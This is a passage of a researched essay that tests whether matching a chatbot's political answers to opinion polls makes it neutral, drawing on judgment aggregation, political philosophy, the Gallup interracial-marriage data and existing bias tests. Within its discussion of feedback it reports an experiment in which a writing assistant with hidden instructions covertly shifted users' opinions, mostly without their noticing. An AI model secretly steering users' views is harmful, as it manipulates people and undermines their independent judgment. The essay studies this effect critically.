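| Share in favour | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each group's views are consistent, and two thirds of the public supports each proposal. A chatbot that gives the majority answer on each one therefore accepts all three, although no respondent does and no government could carry them out together.

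A proportional chatbot has a similar problem if it samples each answer independently, as it would if a user asked the three questions in separate conversations. The probability that it accepts all three proposals is

(2/3)³ = 8/27 ≈ 30%

It accepts exactly two proposals in 12 cases out of 27, one in 6 and none in 1. So in more than half of cases, it gives a combination of answers that no respondent holds. Its total variation distance from the public is 0 for each question taken separately, but 15/27, or about 0.56, for combinations of answers.

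A chatbot that reports the shares doesn't contradict itself, since two thirds of people support each proposal. But a user could easily conclude that most people want all three, when nobody does. To prevent this, the chatbot would need data on how the same people answered all three questions.

### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

Philosophers and economists study this problem as judgment aggregation, the combining of people's judgments on connected questions into one collective set. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee accepts two of these conditions and rejects a different third. Each condition therefore has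 a two-to-one majority, but all three employees reject the sacrifice because each thinks one condition is not met.

They also describe a political party that votes in January to reduce taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. A chatbot is in a similar position when users ask it connected questions on different days.

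List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They consider rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual views, as long as each person's views are complete and consistent.
- It counts everyone equally.
- It treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict.

No such rule can guarantee a collective set of judgments that settles every question, contains no contradiction and includes everything that follows logically from it.

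The budget example shows why. Here, "balance the budget" means "don't both cut taxes and keep spending". All three proposals have equal support, so a rule that meets the conditions must accept or reject all of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting all three, because rejecting a balanced budget means both cutting taxes and keeping spending.

A developer could avoid inconsistent answers by matching the majority on some questions and deriving the other answers from those. If the chatbot matches the majority on taxes and spending, it favours a deficit, although two thirds of people want a balanced budget. If it matches the majority on taxes and the budget, it favours spending cuts. The developer's choice of which questions to match would therefore determine which policy the chatbot favours.

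A chatbot can also avoid contradictions by leaving some questions undecided. If there are k propositions, it can endorse only those that more than (k − 1)/k of people support. For the three budget proposals, the threshold is two thirds. None exceeds it, so the chatbot would say it had no view on any of them. This rule gives a developer a principled reason for abstaining, but the threshold rises to 95% for 20 connected questions, so the chatbot would take positions only where nearly everyone agreed.

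Majority answers are consistent if an odd number of people can stand in a line from left to right so that, for every proposal, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority answers are then the views of the person in the middle. The three budget groups can't be lined up this way, but a majority chatbot would stay coherent on issues that divide people neatly between left and right.

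### Matching questions and matching respondents

The theorem is about rules that produce one collective answer, so it doesn't rule out a proportional chatbot that gives different users different answers. Such a chatbot would be coherent if it matched how often whole sets of answers occur:

P_model(y₁, …, yₙ) ≈ P_population(y₁, …, yₙ)

Here y₁ to yₙ are one person's answers to n questions. A model that matches whole respondents in this way also matches the public on each question, but the reverse is not always true.

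According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, most studies of how well models represent people, including those behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, compare answers one question at a time. The paper's experiment used 193 questions from the World Values Survey to compare two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, represent ten groups. One used persona prompts, and the other used versions of the model trained on Reddit posts from each group.

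The trained versions were closer to people's answers on single questions. But their pattern of which answers rise and fall together from group to group had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human pattern. The correlation was 0.158 for the persona prompts and 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. The experiment tested only one small model and compared group averages rather than individuals, so it can't show how well a larger model would reproduce individual respondents.

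In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) found a clearer trade-off with models they trained on individual people's answers. They trained one version on isolated questions and another on whole questionnaires, where it had a person's earlier answers as input when predicting the next. The table shows one model's results on a survey of teachers' confidence in their own abilities, in countries that weren't in the training data. The figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences, so lower is better.

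| Training | Single questions | Combinations of related answers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated questions | 0.012 | 0.150 |
| Questionnaires in sequence | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| Combined method | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The combined method generates complete questionnaires and then changes how often each one is selected until the share of each answer is right on every question. It needs records of how the same person answered many questions. In this test, it learned from the records of 12,000 teachers.

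Even perfect figures for each question don't show how answers to different questions correlate. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests simulated survey respondents, includes a baseline that samples every answer independently from the real shares. Of the baselines, it is the best at reproducing the distribution of answers and the worst at reproducing the correlations between them.

### Sampling a whole respondent

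A defender of the proportional reading can reply that the chatbot should draw one survey respondent at random and answer every question as that person would. In the budget example, it would always accept exactly two proposals, and it would still support each proposal in two thirds of draws. List and Pettit discuss a similar solution in which one person's judgments decide every question for the group. The chatbot would choose that person by lottery, separately for each user.

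This solves the problem only if the chatbot keeps the same respondent for each user across conversations. If it drew a new one for every conversation, a user who asked about taxes, spending and the budget on three different days would again have an 8 in 27 chance of hearing support for all three.

But keeping the same respondent makes the slant worse for that user. If each answer is drawn independently, a user hears a mix of left-wing and right-wing positions. A user whose chatbot had drawn a committed partisan would hear the same side on guns, taxes and immigration until the chatbot drew another respondent. The average over all users would still match the public.

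Another difficulty is that survey respondents have answered only a limited number of questions, so a model has to infer their other answers. When Bang and colleagues gave three models the demographic details and political leanings of real people, the simulated respondents were too consistent. Their answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The highest figures came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which answered all the questions for each simulated respondent at once.

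Common remedies, such as raising the temperature or adding life stories, weakened the correlations by making the answers more random. With Qwen, another model, personas treated in these ways switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when asked the same question twice, about twice the human rate. Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona stable, randomly chosen departures from its party's line, which brought the correlations closer to the human pattern. They also steadied the answers by sharpening the probabilities, so that each persona gave its most probable answer more often. With both changes, Qwen's personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases. The improvement was only partial for GPT-6.1-Sol, whose probabilities the researchers couldn't access and so couldn't sharpen.

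A simulated respondent's answers can also depend on the order of the questions. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each answer. They built each respondent one answer at a time, using each generated answer to predict the next. If the probabilities are consistent with each other, asking about credit-card debt before car loans should produce the same population as asking in the reverse order. In both cases they tested, the two orders produced different populations. A chatbot with this fault would represent a somewhat different public depending on what the user asked first.

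Individual predictions could also be far off. Among men who described themselves as having traditional values, 56% told Pew that men and women are similar in their workplace abilities, but Jev predicted 16%.

Using only real respondents would avoid these errors, but it wouldn't guarantee coherent answers. List and Pettit assume that each person's judgments are complete and consistent, but concede that this is often untrue in practice. Some real voters probably want lower taxes, unchanged spending and a balanced budget. A chatbot that sampled one of these voters would have to repeat the contradiction to match.

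## Whether prevailing opinion is neutral

A chatbot could match public opinion perfectly, down to the contradictions of individual voters, and people could still disagree about whether it was neutral, because neutrality is a claim about fairness that a statistical match doesn't establish. As Stray and colleagues noted, research on models' opinions doesn't connect matching to neutrality, so survey matching needs some other justification.

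### The case for matching

Today, the company that makes a chatbot usually sets its policy for answering political questions. Free Systems argues that neither governments nor a few technology executives should impose their worldviews, and that companies can instead take the default from "the pulse of the American people." The author, who advises Meta on unrelated matters, means the public's ratings of chatbots' answers, but the argument also applies to opinion polls. A company committed to a published survey can't quietly change its chatbot's position on gun control because a new president complains.

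Matching a well-conducted poll also gives every person the same weight. In text from the internet, by contrast, people who write a lot count for more than people who write little, and in post-training a few raters can count for more than everyone else.

Outsiders can also check how closely a chatbot matches a poll if the company has published its choice of questions, distance measure and readout method, because the comparison doesn't require a model to judge bias. According to Free Systems, Anthropic and OpenAI both used their own models to judge whether their chatbots' answers were biased, and models' ratings of slant frequently differ from Americans' ratings.

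If matching means giving each answer in proportion to its public support, it also represents minority views without exaggerating their support. A chatbot that matches this way expresses a view held by 2% of people in 2 out of 100 conversations. One that gives only the majority answer never expresses that view, and one that gives two sides equal time treats it as if half the country held it.

These advantages are real, but the company keeps more control than the argument implies. No neutral procedure can determine which population it should poll, and it also chooses the questions. Committing to a poll mainly stops the company from adjusting individual answers afterwards. This is useful, but a company could strictly follow an open and egalitarian procedure and still end up favouring one view over another.

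### From what people think to what is fair

A poll shows how many people hold each view, but not how someone who wants to be fair to all of them should treat those views. Political philosophers have debated a similar problem under the name "liberal neutrality", the idea that the state shouldn't favour one conception of a good life, such as a religious one, over another. Their debate is about governments, which can tax and punish people, but Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that its abstract principles also apply to AI developers.

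Philosophers have usually defined neutrality by either the intentions behind a policy or its effects. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten 2012) divides intentions into aims and justifications, and adds neutrality of treatment. The table applies these definitions to a chatbot that matches a poll.

| Kind of neutrality | What violates it | Does a matched chatbot violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Trying to make one view more or less successful | No, if the developer only wants to match the poll |
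| Justification | Acting on a judgement about the value of one view | No, for the same reason |
| Effects | Making one view more successful without doing the same for its rivals | It depends on how users react |
| Treatment | Accommodating one view more than its rivals | It depends on whether views or people should get equal treatment |

John Rawls's wording, which Fisher and colleagues quote, belongs in the first row. He wrote that neutrality may mean that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", such as a religion. Survey matching does well by that standard, because a developer can match a poll on abortion without wanting either side to gain or having an opinion about which side is right.

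But good intentions aren't enough to make a policy neutral. Patten describes legislators who make the majority's religion the official one. They don't know whether it is true, but they expect people to respect the government more if it is associated with the religion most of them share. Their aim is effective government, and their justification involves no judgement about religion, but most people would say the policy isn't neutral. A company that gave every user the majority answer because the majority would then trust its chatbot would be doing much the same thing.

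Judging neutrality by a policy's effects explains what is wrong with an official religion, but almost no policy is neutral by that standard. Patten points out that even basic freedoms make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive, and liberals don't think the state owes anyone compensation for that.

Joseph Raz, a well-known critic of liberal neutrality, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an action is neutral only relative to a baseline, and that nobody has rational grounds for choosing one baseline over the others (see Iwasa 2010, *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*).

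Raz's example was a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, neither of which traded with Uruguay. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something that both armies needed but only one was short of. Sending nothing is neutral if the baseline is the absence of trade, but it hurts the army with the shortage if the baseline is what Uruguay could have done. Wojciech Sadurski replied that reasonable expectations settle the matter, since neither side had counted on Uruguay's help. Iwasa objects that what people can reasonably expect depends on their assumptions.

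Survey matching uses current public opinion as its baseline. Its defenders could adapt Sadurski's reply and say that people expect a general-purpose chatbot to reflect the range of opinion they meet in their own country. Some people probably do, but others expect it to explain the arguments or stay out of politics, and a poll about the policy itself can't show which expectation is reasonable.

Current opinion may also be an unfair starting point. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society can oppress people without passing laws, and that they need protection against "the tyranny of the prevailing opinion". He thought this pressure could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it reaches further into everyday life and is harder to escape.

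A chatbot that gives everyone the majority answer adds to that pressure. A proportional chatbot does express unpopular opinions, but only as often as people under the existing pressure still hold them and admit them to a pollster.

Survey matching differs from an election, although a defender can point out that few people think it unfair when the larger side wins an election. An election has to produce one government, so somebody must lose, but a chatbot doesn't have to choose between two views of abortion. Elections also follow a campaign in which both sides can argue their case, whereas a user may first hear about an issue from a chatbot.

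This objection defeats the claim that matching public opinion is neutral by definition. A developer needs a further argument for treating views according to their popularity, and that argument depends on what neutrality is for. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, one that people adopt for the sake of something else. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway only to keep its friendship with neutral Sweden. *Neutrality, Political*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly concludes that what neutrality requires must reflect the deeper values that justify it. Matching suits a developer that wants to limit its own power or leave public opinion as it is, but it suits other purposes much less well.

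### An unjust majority

Gallup, an American polling company, has asked since 1958 whether people approve of marriage between Black and white Americans. The figures up to 2007 are from *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007), and the last is from Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021).

| Year | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 94% |
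| 1968 | 20% | 73% |
| 1983 | 43% | 50% |
| 1991 | 48% | 42% |
| 1997 | 64% | 27% |
| 2007 | 77% | 17% |
| 2021 | 94% | – |

Gallup changed its terms for Black Americans over the years, but new wording can't plausibly explain a rise in approval of interracial marriage from 4% to 94%. A chatbot that expressed each view as often as the public held it would have condemned these marriages in 94 of every 100 conversations about them in 1958. If it always gave the majority view instead, it would have condemned them to every user who asked until some time between 1983 and 1991.

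A chatbot that had approved of interracial marriage in every conversation since 1958 would have had a total variation distance from the public of 0.96 in 1958 and 0.06 in 2021. By survey matching, it would have gone from extremely biased to nearly neutral without changing its answers.

The national figures on interracial marriage also don't show how opinion differed by race. In 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans, 56% of Black Americans approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17% of white Americans. A chatbot matched to national opinion that year would have disapproved in 73% of its conversations with Black users, although most of them approved. White Americans' opinion determined the national result because they outnumbered Black Americans, even though the question was about whom Black Americans could marry.

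The best reply is that being neutral is different from being right. A moderator of a televised debate on interracial marriage in 1958 would have let opponents speak, and few people would have called that biased. If neutrality required correct answers to moral questions, someone would have to decide which answers were correct, and people want a neutral chatbot largely because they don't trust anyone to decide that for them.

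Raz draws a similar distinction with an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, which Iwasa retells. Two children quarrel, and each asks their father for support. If he refuses to intervene, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win. Raz says the father has been neutral but unfair to the weaker child, and that in some circumstances there isn't even a preliminary reason to be neutral.

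This reply works best if the chatbot only reports opinion. Telling a user in 1958 that 94% of Americans disapproved would have been accurate, and it might have helped a couple decide where to live. The reply works much less well if the chatbot expresses the disapproval itself, because the chatbot would then be condemning the marriage rather than letting other people condemn it, as the moderator does.

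A developer can also restrict which questions the matching covers. Patten argues that the state has no reason to be neutral toward ways of life that reject other people's freedom to pursue their own. Someone who demands neutrality toward such a view is asking for a freedom he would deny to others. Patten also regards refusing marriage to same-sex couples as itself a departure from neutrality, and the same reasoning would apply to a ban on interracial marriage. A chatbot could therefore match opinion on tax rates but not on whether some citizens should have fewer rights than others.

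The weakness of this restriction is that people have to apply it without hindsight. Developers in 1958 would have belonged to a public that disapproved of interracial marriage by 94% to 4%, and many of them would probably have seen the issue as an ordinary controversy. Readers today may be making similar mistakes about questions that seem ordinary to them.

The history of this poll shows that matching public opinion isn't enough to make a chatbot acceptable, and that a developer has to protect basic rights by some means other than a poll. It doesn't refute survey matching as a definition of neutrality, because a neutral answer can be unjust.

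### Questions with factual answers

Pollsters also ask questions that evidence can settle. Suppose 80% of people believe correctly that a country's crime rate fell last year, and 20% believe that it rose. A chatbot that gave answers in those proportions would tell one user in five something false. A chatbot that always gave the majority's answer would tell every user the truth, but only because most people happened to be right.

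A chatbot that reports the poll avoids this, since it can say that 20% of people think crime rose and add that it fell. But then the accurate part of the answer comes from crime statistics, and the poll is only extra information.

An obvious remedy is to match opinion only on questions of value. Stray and colleagues restrict their own work on neutrality similarly, asking whether people favour carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing. One workable rule is to treat a question as one of value if two people who agreed on all the relevant facts could still reasonably answer it differently. This rule would exclude whether temperatures have risen but include whether to tax carbon, since one person may care more about future generations and the other about today's fuel bills.

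Many survey questions mix fact and judgment. One question used by Durmus and colleagues is whether the US government respects its people's personal freedoms. The answer depends partly on what the government has done, which is a matter of record, and partly on what counts as respect. A developer could split the question and match opinion only on the second part, but the pollster never asked that part separately, so there is no distribution of answers to match.

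Mistakes about facts also affect answers to questions of value. Suppose half the public wrongly believes that crime is rising, and 80% of those people want longer prison sentences, compared with 40% of everyone else. Total support is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%

If the mistake alone explains the difference between the groups, correcting it would reduce support to 40%. Longer prison sentences are a question of value under the rule above, so a matched chatbot would support them 60% of the time. The same chatbot would say, if asked, that crime had fallen, which contradicts the belief that produced the majority.

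The developer could match only the respondents who got the facts right. In the example, the chatbot would then support longer sentences 40% of the time. But better-informed respondents may differ from others in education, income and age, so this would give some groups more weight than their numbers justify. It would also give up the principle that every person counts equally, which was one of the main reasons for using a poll.

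Separating questions that evidence has settled from the rest brings back another problem that matching was supposed to solve. People on opposite sides of an issue often disagree about the facts too, and each side may accuse the developer of presenting the other side's opinions as facts. Free Systems calls it "enormously difficult" to decide where a question is empirical and the evidence is settled, and recommends that companies be open about how they decide.

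Not sorting the questions would be worse, however. In February 2024, Google's Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that both were bad and that each person could decide. Free Systems cites this as an example of a company pursuing neutrality without regard to truth. A chatbot that matched polls on every question would make a similar mistake, because it would give a false answer as often as people believed it.

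Factual questions therefore limit the scope of survey matching but do not refute it. Many questions fall outside that scope, and the developer rather than the public decides which ones.

### Large groups and small ones

A mediator in a dispute between a landlord and 50 tenants is supposed to treat the two sides alike, whatever their size. If she gave the tenants 50 minutes to speak for every minute she gave the landlord, she would be treating all 51 people equally, but nobody would call her neutral.

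Stray and colleagues base their account of neutrality on this kind of mediation. They argue that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, and that one source everyone trusts is better than separate sources for rival groups. A group that makes up 10% of the public has little reason to trust a chatbot that argues against it in nine conversations out of ten. In a footnote, however, Stray and colleagues allow that some people may prefer balance proportional to the number of people on each side.

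Patten's account of neutral treatment helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose a town opens a field to anyone who wants to play a team sport. Many residents play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, so the cricketers may never gather enough people for a game. Patten still considers the policy neutral, because neutral treatment requires only that both groups have the same right to use the field, not that they succeed equally.

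In this example, the town gives cricketers the same right to book the field as everyone else, even though there are fewer of them. The closest equivalent is a chatbot that would explain any view equally well to whoever asked, regardless of its popularity. A defender of proportional answers can also try to use the example, by saying that each person has the same influence on the chatbot, just as each resident can use the field, and that unpopular views do badly only because few people hold them. But a proportional chatbot is more like a town that allots time on the field by the number of players.

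A developer can measure equal treatment in different ways, even among people who count equally. Iwasa imagines three people whose preferred amounts of something are −4, 1 and 6 on a scale. The average is 1, so a state that provides that amount gives the middle person exactly what he wants and leaves the other two 5 points away.

A chatbot that picked one of the three positions at random would express each person's view a third of the time, but its answers would be on average 5 points from each outer person's view and only 3.3 points from the middle person's. It would therefore treat all three equally if that means expressing their views equally often, but not if it means giving answers that are equally close to their views on average.

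Proportion has one major advantage over parity. Equal treatment requires someone to decide how many sides there are. Suppose 60% of people support legalising a drug and 40% oppose it. With two sides, each gets half the time. If the supporters split over whether shops or only pharmacies should sell it, there are three sides and the opponents' share falls to a third, even though nobody has changed their mind about legalisation. Under proportional treatment, the opponents get 40% in both cases.

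Parity can also give a fringe view far more attention than it deserves. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing perspectives equally can make less credible ones seem just as valid. Free Systems describes similar complaints about the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said it led networks to avoid such issues for fear of having to give airtime to everyone who wanted it.

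These are serious problems for anyone who adopts parity, but they don't make proportion neutral between views. A developer could use popularity to decide whether a view has enough support to count as a side, and then treat all sides equally. This would exclude a view held by 2% of people but give a view held by 40% the same hearing as one held by 60%. The cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, and the developer would still have to decide how to divide supporters into camps.

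Survey matching fails as a general definition of neutrality, as the comparison with a mediator shows for disputes between two recognised sides. Answers in proportion to public opinion treat people equally, but people who ask for a neutral account of a dispute usually want its sides treated equally. Matching can still be the right standard when the numbers are what matter, such as when a user asks what the public thinks.

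### When the chatbot changes the poll

Chatbots can influence the people whom pollsters later interview, so public opinion may not be a fixed standard. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. It had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

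In a survey after the task, 45% of those who used the supportive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without help. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Most users didn't notice the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their views, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

The researchers deliberately made the assistant strongly one-sided and chose a topic on which people were unlikely to have entrenched views. They also measured opinion in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted. An ordinary chatbot's influence on someone's view of abortion is probably much smaller.

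Newer research suggests the effect isn't limited to social media. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, opinionated models consistently changed people's minds across a range of social issues. Conversations with a model also changed political attitudes in three experiments from 2025 and 2026 cited by Stray and colleagues, and in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues.

The same concern motivated *IssueBench* (2025), a dataset of about 2.5 million writing requests. *IssueBench* warns that a widely used model that tended to write negatively about regulating AI could plausibly turn its users, and eventually society, against regulation. AI may also change what public opinion appears to be. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates whether readers get a different impression of writers' opinions when the writers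 have used AI. A developer who judged public opinion from online posts could not avoid any such error, though a pollster could by interviewing the writers.

A simple illustration shows how this influence could feed back into a poll. Suppose 60% of a large population supports a policy. In each round, everyone asks a chatbot about it, and a random 5% adopt whatever answer they hear. Nothing else changes anyone's mind, and a new poll follows every round. If s is the share in favour and the chatbot answers in proportion to the latest poll, then on average

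next s = 0.95s + 0.05s = s

Some supporters hear opposition and switch, but just as many opponents switch the other way. If the chatbot gives everyone the majority answer, by contrast, the opposition shrinks by 5% in every round, and support after ten rounds is

1 − 0.4 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 76%

The table also includes a chatbot that supports the policy in half its conversations and opposes it in the other half.

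| Chatbot's answers | Support at the start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Majority | 60% | 62% | 76% |
| Half and half | 60% | 59.5% | 56% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't predict what a real chatbot would do. Five percent per round is less than Jakesch and colleagues' result might suggest. About 65% of people without an assistant didn't say social media was good, so a 10-point increase amounts to roughly 15% of them. But a chatbot probably couldn't repeat such an effect ten times on the same people, who also hear from friends, newspapers and politicians.

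The majority chatbot would also appear to become less biased. Its score on OpinionQA's measure would rise from 0.60 to 0.76 without any change in its answers, because the public had moved toward them. A small initial difference in support could also grow large. After ten rounds, support that began at 51% would reach about 71%, while support that began at 49% would fall to about 29%.

The majority reading fails as an account of neutrality, at least for a chatbot with many users, because such a chatbot can better meet the standard by exerting more political influence, which the standard is meant to detect.

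The proportional reading is still defensible, and perhaps the best argument for it comes from the illustration. If neutrality means having no net effect on public opinion, proportional answers are neutral, unlike half-and-half ones, but this depends on two conditions.

Matching a chatbot's answers to a poll assumes that the poll is up to date. Gallup found 48% approval of marriage between Black and white Americans in 1994 and 64% in 1997. If a chatbot had kept using the 1994 figure after approval reached 64%, ten rounds under the same assumptions would have pulled approval back to about 58%. A chatbot using an old poll would thus slow social change, even if nobody intended it to.

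The other condition is that both answers are equally persuasive. Suppose 5% of opponents who hear support change their minds, but only 3% of supporters who hear opposition do. Proportional answers would then raise support from 60% to about 65% over ten rounds. To correct for this, a developer would have to measure how persuasive each answer was and give the more persuasive one less often, so the chatbot would no longer match the poll.

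A chatbot that reports percentages might also influence people, if some of them tend to join whichever side they hear is ahead. Even an accurate report would then increase the majority's lead. Including the arguments on each side could reduce this effect, but people would then be influenced by whichever side's arguments were more persuasive.

Feedback therefore limits the proportional reading without ruling it out, but it makes the choice between proportion and parity harder to avoid. When 60% of the public supports a policy, a chatbot that gives one-sided answers pushes opinion toward an even split if it takes each side equally often. To leave opinion unchanged, it has to take the majority side more often. It can take each side equally often and leave opinion unchanged only if the public is already evenly divided.

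## How survey matching compares with other tests of neutrality

Survey matching scores a chatbot by how often it gives each answer across many conversations. Most other tests score the reply a user reads, so a chatbot that explains both sides of gun control to everyone can get credit for doing so. These other tests differ in who judges the reply and what counts as a perfect score.

### Maximum equal approval

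Stray and colleagues call a reply neutral when people on both sides of an issue approve of it about equally, and as much as possible. Let s₁(x, y) be one side's average approval of reply y to prompt x, and s₂(x, y) the other side's. A reply is on the Pareto frontier if no other reply would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral reply is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

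y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

This is the point of maximum equal approval. Limiting the choice to the frontier rules out replies that both sides dislike equally. For example, a refusal with 0.3 approval from each side is balanced, but it is excluded if another reply gets 0.6 from one side and 0.65 from the other.

To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 questions of value that divide Americans, on issues such as abortion, deportation and school vouchers. For each issue they took ten prompts ranging from neutral to highly charged, nearly all from Reddit posts. Five chatbots gave their default replies. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, also argued each side separately and wrote a balanced reply, with a paragraph of equal length for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs.

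The 7,434 American participants each stated their position on four issues and read one reply about each issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each reply, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. On the researchers' scale, 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". The last column of the table shows how often each reply came closest to maximum equal approval.

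| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Closest to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

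On every issue, one of the eight replies has to come closest, so the balanced reply could come closest 60% of the time without being the best reply possible. Its approval scores are stronger evidence, because each side rated it only 0.06 lower than a reply arguing that side's own case. Equal approval isn't enough by itself, since the two sides gave Grok's default reply nearly equal scores but other replies usually scored higher with both.

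The balanced reply did worse than average on some issues. On abortion, it lost 26% of conservatives' approval compared with a reply on their own side, and on cutting police funding it lost 14% of liberals' approval. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

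Other participants complained of false balance, meaning that the reply treated unequal positions as equal. Participants gave very low ratings to 4% of the balanced replies, and they made this complaint in about a tenth of those cases, or roughly 4 per 1,000 balanced replies. The figure is approximate because a language model sorted the comments. In 45% of the low-rated cases, participants called the balanced reply one-sided. People with strong views often see even-handed coverage as hostile to them, which limits how much approval any reply can get.

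People can also approve of a reply that is inaccurate. Stray and colleagues expect misleading arguments to lose approval from the side they work against, but they haven't tested this. If both sides believed the same mistake, a reply that repeated it would probably lose no approval.

Their test uses polls to find the sides of an issue. The researchers searched past surveys for the question that best captured each dispute, then sorted participants by their answers to it. For gun control, they based their question on one that pollsters had asked in 39 surveys between 1993 and 2024. The size of each side doesn't affect the target, because the researchers average approval within each side. If support for stricter gun laws rose from 60% to 80%, survey matching would require a different mix of answers, but the same balanced reply could still be neutral under their test.

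Sorting people issue by issue also avoids assuming that every dispute is between liberals and conservatives. Most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main left-right division.

### Slant as users perceive it

Researchers can also ask people directly which side a reply favours. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. A perfect score is zero, meaning people see no lean toward either party.

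People saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies tested, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Because Democrats mostly agreed, partisan resentment is unlikely to explain the result. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. When models were instructed to be neutral, people found their answers less biased and of higher quality.

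A reply can also score zero for slant without being much use. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may have no slant and still win little approval. Averaging across replies can hide slant. On an evenly divided question, a proportional chatbot would argue for the left in half its answers and for the right in the other half, so its average slant could be zero even if people saw a slant in every answer.

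Hall acknowledges that people may perceive a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as biased. Harrison adds that a neutral tone could reinforce the status quo. Survey matching has similar problems, but measuring perceived slant at least shows how readers perceive real replies.

### Coverage of views

A reply can seem neutral because it leaves out everything except a bland middle position. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, test for this by measuring Overton pluralism, the degree to which a single reply covers all the reasonable views on a question:

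coverage = views represented / views that people hold

Researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, who each answered three of 60 questions in their own words. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the replies of eight models represented their perspective, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. A reply covers a group's view if the people in that group rate it at least 4 on average.

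The models covered between 35% and 41% of views on average. Replies that each represented only one view would have scored about 17%. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the total to only 69%. These results depend on a demanding threshold, since a group that rated a reply 3.9 counts as unrepresented.

Popularity matters only in a second version of the score, which weights each view by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, the researchers found six views. A reply that covered only the most popular view, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by about 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33, without weights and about 0.66 with them. The weighted version still differs from survey matching, because a reply that includes every view gets the full score regardless of how much space it gives each one.

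Among the seven models also included in the study of perceived slant, those with better coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). With so few models, this could easily be chance, but it fits the idea that a reply can avoid seeming biased by leaving views out.

Stray and colleagues object that adding another view always improves a reply's coverage score, even if it makes the reply harder to read or loses another group's approval. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. There is also little evidence about coverage for particular countries or groups, as the four eligible studies Wu and Bodhwani found all used an undivided population as their reference.

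### The companies' tests

AI companies mostly use language models as judges, which is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposite political positions. For example, one might ask for an essay in favour of a party's healthcare policy and the other for an essay in favour of its rival's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

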